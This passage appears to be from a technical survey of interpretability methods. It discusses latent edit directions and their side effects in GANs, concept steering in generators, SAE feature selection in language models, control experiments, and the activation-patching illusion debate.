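How far an edit could go depended on the category. The colour direction turned red sports cars blue but couldn't recolour fire trucks, nearly all of which are red in the training photographs. To test this more widely, Jahanian and colleagues took 100 categories and generated 200 images of each at both ends of every direction. They compared the distance between the property's averages at the two ends with how much the property varied in real photographs of that category. The correlation was 0.59 for brightness,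 0.39 for vertical position, 0.37 for size and 0.28 for horizontal position. Variation in the training data therefore accounts for between 8% and 35% of the differences between categories.

Changing the training data gives more direct evidence. On handwritten digits, adding transformed copies of the training images made a small GAN's outputs match the intended edits more closely, and training the generator and the edit direction together improved the match further. Neither approach produced realistic edits on a more varied collection of small photographs. The training data doesn't set an absolute limit, though, since StyleGAN could generate green faces.

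If a colour edit fails on fire trucks, the direction may still control colour in general. The generator may have learned too little about fire trucks in other colours.

Side effects at extreme settings are just as hard to interpret. Shen and colleagues found that a long pose edit in StyleGAN's Z space also changed the person's skin colour, while short edits looked similar in Z and W. A side effect that appears only with large edits is weak evidence of how the generator links pose and skin colour in ordinary images. The fairest test measures side effects within the range that randomly drawn codes reach.

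### When a glasses direction also carries age

Some side effects appear even with small edits. InterFaceGAN's glasses direction in PGGAN also makes people look older, and there are several possible reasons.

Suppose a generator's latent code has two numbers, z₁ for glasses and z₂ for age. A perfect classifier would lead to the direction (1, 0), which adds only glasses. But if the classifier treats wrinkles as a sign of glasses, and in effect scores z₁ + 0.5z₂, the fitted direction scaled to length 1 is (0.89, 0.45). Each unit step along it then also raises age by 0.45 because the classifier mixes the two attributes, even though the generator keeps them separate.

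Now suppose the classifier is perfect but the generator sets age to 0.5z₁ + 0.87z₂. The fitted direction is (1, 0), and each step still raises age by 0.5. This time the generator links the attributes, perhaps because they were linked in its training photographs.

Shen and colleagues found that attributes were correlated about as strongly in PGGAN's training photographs as in its generated images, which suggests that the generator learned the link between age and glasses from the photographs. Correlations also differed between training sets. Smiling and gender were unrelated in CelebA-HQ, the celebrity photographs used for PGGAN, but correlated in FFHQ, the collection used for StyleGAN.

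However, the same classifier scored both the photographs and the generated images. If it mistakes wrinkles for glasses, its labels will show a false correlation in both. Having people label a sample of each would remove this doubt.

The sample used to fit a direction also matters. Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, noticed that most of PGGAN's faces with glasses were old men, while most of those without were young women. They generated a million faces and selected about 1,000 in which every combination of glasses, gender, smile and age was about equally common. The glasses direction was the average code of faces with glasses minus the average code of faces without. They then edited 2,000 faces and measured how much each score changed:

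| How they found the glasses direction | Glasses | More male | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| InterFaceGAN with projection | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Balanced sample | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

All three rows used the same generator, so most of the side effect on age and gender came from the choice of direction. The generator can add glasses with little effect on either.

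Balancing the sample has much the same effect as projection. In a balanced sample, faces with and without glasses have nearly the same average age. If attribute scores are linear in z, the difference between the two groups' average codes is therefore nearly perpendicular to the age direction, as it is after projection. The similar results in the last two rows are consistent with this. Neither method shows that the generator has a separate internal quantity for glasses.

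Balancing the sample helped less with the age direction. InterFaceGAN's age direction changed the gender score by 0.31, about twice as much as it changed the age score (0.15). With a balanced sample, the gender score still changed by 0.13, almost as much as the age score (0.14). The classifier, the generator or both could be causing the remaining change in gender.

In *SC2GAN*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also conclude that StyleGAN2 inherits the link between age and glasses from its training photographs, and that adjusting directions fails when attributes are strongly correlated. They instead generate faces with rare combinations of attributes and use these to correct the directions. In *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs* (2022), longer edits along straight age directions caused more unwanted changes to gender and glasses.

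### Reading a concept and steering it

A concept may be easy to read from a layer but hard to change there. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, and later layers use only the first. The second neuron predicts the image as well as the first does, but changing it doesn't affect the image.

In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how well concepts such as "smiling" could be read and steered in frozen GANs and diffusion models. They cut each model in two and trained a small network, in two versions, to read the concepts from the activations at the cut.

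The concept-bottleneck autoencoder has an encoder, which converts the activations into concept scores and 40 unlabelled numbers, and a decoder, which converts these back into activations for the rest of the model. Each yes-or-no concept has two scores, such as one for "smiling" and one for "not smiling". To steer the image, a user swaps the two scores. The concept controller is a simpler version with only the encoder. To steer the image with it, an algorithm searches for a small change δ to the activations w, with no entry larger than 0.1, so that the encoder detects the desired concept in w + δ.

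Kulkarni and colleagues used these measures:

- **Concept accuracy** is how often the module agrees with a separate image classifier, over 5,000 generated images.
- **Steerability** starts from 5,000 images that lack the target concept, according to the classifier. It is the percentage that have the concept after the intervention.

In a small GAN that generates 64 × 64 faces, the autoencoder identified eight concepts with 87% accuracy and steered them successfully 47% of the time. The controller achieved 88% and 51%. These figures exaggerate the gap between identifying and steering because the two measures have different baselines. Random guessing would be right half the time for an evenly split concept, while an intervention that does nothing would have a steering success rate of 0%.

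The search also works with the autoencoder's encoder, which makes it possible to compare two ways of steering with the same reader. The table gives percentages for four of the models. DDPM is a diffusion model that works directly on pixels:

| Model | Concept accuracy | Steering by swapping scores | Steering by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GAN, faces | 86.6 | 47.3 | 61.1 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 86.0 | 40.3 | 61.7 |
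| StyleGAN2, birds | 81.3 | 10.5 | 65.1 |
| DDPM, faces (256 × 256) | 89.8 | 23.5 | 50.5 |

For birds, steerability rose from 10.5% to 65.1% with no change to the model or the reader. A low score can therefore result from a poor method of intervention, even if the generator uses the concept at that layer.

The low DDPM score for swapping may be partly due to timing. The module acts only after sampling has counted down to step 400, because earlier images are too noisy to read. In Asyrp's experiments on a different face model, the edit that added a smile was complete by step 513, so the model may already have determined much of the face before the module acts.

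Steerability also depends on where in the network the edit is made. In the small GAN, it fell from 47.3% near the middle to 27.1% close to the output, while concept accuracy stayed reasonable everywhere, according to Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues' *Appendix*. The late layers still contain readable information about a smile, but little of the network remains after them to adjust the rest of the face.

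The difference between reading an attribute and steering it was greatest for gender. In StyleGAN2, human raters agreed with the autoencoder's "male" or "female" label in 94% of cases. But when the researchers swapped the scores to make men look female, raters saw the intended change in only 18% of images, compared with 77% for edits to smiling.

Steerability also doesn't measure side effects, as Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge. An edit that makes a face smile counts as a success even if it also changes the hair colour. Allowing larger changes to the activations raised steerability further but made the images worse.

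### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar split between what they call input features and output features among the SAE features of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input features are active on particular words in the text, while output features make the model more likely to produce particular words. Few features did both. Input features were most common in early layers and output features in late ones.

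One feature in an early layer was active on words like "primary". At high strength, amplifying it made the model keep repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying it didn't make the model write about anything primary. Amplifying a feature for hair in a late layer produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

To find output features, Arad and colleagues amplified each feature while the model processed a neutral phrase, and measured whether the feature's associated words became more likely. Discarding features with little effect raised the average steering score on AxBench, the benchmark on which SAEs had done poorly, from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. These are increases by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, which is relative to the lower scores in the original AxBench study. Prompting still did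 best, with scores of about 1.07.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it. This is a reason to doubt how features are usually chosen for image models. *D-Scope*, for example, picks a feature based on the image patches that activate it. The closest equivalent of Arad and colleagues' filter would be to add each candidate feature to a few unrelated images and keep the features that produce the desired object or colour.

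### Random neurons, random directions and untrained networks

A control experiment shows how large an effect to expect if the hypothesis is false. In the artifact experiment of *GAN Dissection*, the control was switching off 20 random neurons.

Random neurons are a fair control only if ablating them changes the activations about as much as ablating the neurons being tested. Weak channels are therefore a poor control for channels with massive activations. Random directions can have the same problem. In StyleGAN2's W space, most of them hardly alter the image, so almost any direction that has a visible effect will look special in comparison. A stricter control would compare directions that change the image by the same amount overall.

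Testing many pairs of neurons and concepts can also produce matches by chance. Matching 512 neurons with the 390 objects, parts and materials in *GAN Dissection* means testing 199,680 pairs. If one pair in 1,000 matched by chance, there would be about 200 false matches. One can estimate the number of chance matches by counting matches again after randomly rotating the activations, as *Network Dissection* did for a classifier.

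*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for a further control, a network with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a dead salmon was shown photographs of people in a brain scanner. The study found "activity" related to the people's emotions because the analysis hadn't corrected for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result with an untrained language model. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a simple classifier could partly predict the sentiment from them. The paper also cites work in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in untrained transformers.

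These results are possible because random layers scramble their input without destroying all the information in it. Reading a concept from a trained layer is impressive only if it works much better than reading it from an untrained one.

An untrained generator doesn't produce faces, so researchers can't label its images as smiling or not. They could instead label the trained generator's images and try to predict those labels from the activations of an untrained copy given the same latent codes. For ablations, they could randomise one block and leave the rest intact. None of the generator results described so far includes this kind of comparison.

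### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way in which an intervention can have exactly the expected effect and still point to the wrong mechanism. They studied activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one input and copies some of its activations into a run on another. It is possible to copy only the coordinate along a direction v of length 1. If r_A and r_B are the activations for the two inputs, patching from A into B gives

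r_B + (v·r_A − v·r_B)v.

Their example is a network that returns its input x. It has three hidden neurons with values h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third neuron carries x to the output. The first is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but the output would change if it weren't.

Now consider a patch from input 5 into input 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected and dormant neurons. The coordinates along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the activations (1, 0, 1). This gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly the output for input 5, although neither of the first two neurons affects the output in normal use. The patch succeeds because it takes information about the input from the disconnected neuron and uses it to activate the dormant one.

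Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. They trained a direction in a feedforward layer that seemed to play little part in the task. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, but by only 13.5% when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% without the disconnected part, so patching along a direction can also find a real mechanism.

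Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They see it as ordinary geometry, since activations normally vary along some directions that later layers ignore. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the patches in the feedforward layer changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share such a task, so shifting the preference halfway is already substantial.

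In their main counterexample, Wu and colleagues apply the test to the three-neuron network's third neuron, which does carry the signal. Removing the disconnected part of its direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject the correct direction.

But the 1.8 depends on the vector's length. The patching formula needs a vector of length 1, and this one has length 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it gives exactly 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, because in a network with a single output every direction has the same connected part, apart from its length. The example is therefore too small for the test to distinguish a correct direction from a misleading one. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden layer would make the two directions swap roles. The argument is stronger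 in real networks, where such a rotation would have to mix different components.

The two sides seem to have moved closer since then. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a coauthor of the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues published in 2024.

Both papers experimented only on language models, and none of the image-generator studies discussed here tests for the effect. In GPT-2 Small, a feedforward layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. Diffusion transformers usually have feedforward layers of similar proportions, so the conditions for the effect exist in them too.

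Adding a vector, the most common edit in image generators, can mislead in an even simpler way. In the three-neuron network, adding 2 to the dormant neuron also changes the output from 1 to 5. One check is whether the coordinate along the direction already differs between unedited images with and without the attribute. InterFaceGAN's directions pass this check because their boundaries classify unedited codes. A shift trained only to produce a smile, as in Asyrp, might fail it.

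### Objects that a generator leaves out

All these tests cover only things that a model generates. A search for directions or neurons usually starts from generated images, so it can't reveal an object that never appears in them. If no neuron matches "person", the generator might represent people across many neurons, or it might not generate people at all.

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared generated images with training photographs to find missing objects. They ran a segmentation network on 10,000 of each and calculated the average area covered by each of 336 kinds of object. A PGGAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences. StyleGAN's bedrooms were closer to the real ones than PGGAN's but still had too few doors, wardrobes and people.

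They summarised the differences with the FID formula, using object areas in place of image features. The distance from real bedrooms was 428.4 for an older GAN, 85.2 for PGGAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two samples of real photographs differed by 5.6, so sampling error alone would not explain even StyleGAN's distance.

Averages don't show what the generator does in a scene where a person belongs. Bau and colleagues therefore tried to make PGGAN reproduce particular photographs. Finding a code z for a photograph worked poorly, so they searched for activations r at an early layer such that the remaining layers f produce a close match:

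x ≈ f(r).

The whole generator can make only images that f can make. So if no activations let f draw a person, no code will let the generator draw one.

In the reconstructions, large human figures disappeared and the scene continued where they had been. The parallel lines of a fence disappeared too. The generator omitted these objects rather than drawing them badly, so checking its images for flaws would not have exposed the problem. When the bedroom generator had to reproduce a dining table with a white cloth, it drew something like a bed with a white sheet.

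The reconstructions are good evidence that the generator omits objects such as people, but they don't prove it. The search reproduced the generator's own images with over 99% accuracy, so Bau and colleagues conclude that large errors on photographs must come from the generator rather than the search. But the search also penalised activations far from an initial guess, so it may have missed unusual activations that would draw a person.

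Rarity in the training data doesn't fully explain the omissions. People are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet people are among the objects the generator omits. Bau and colleagues don't settle what causes the omissions.
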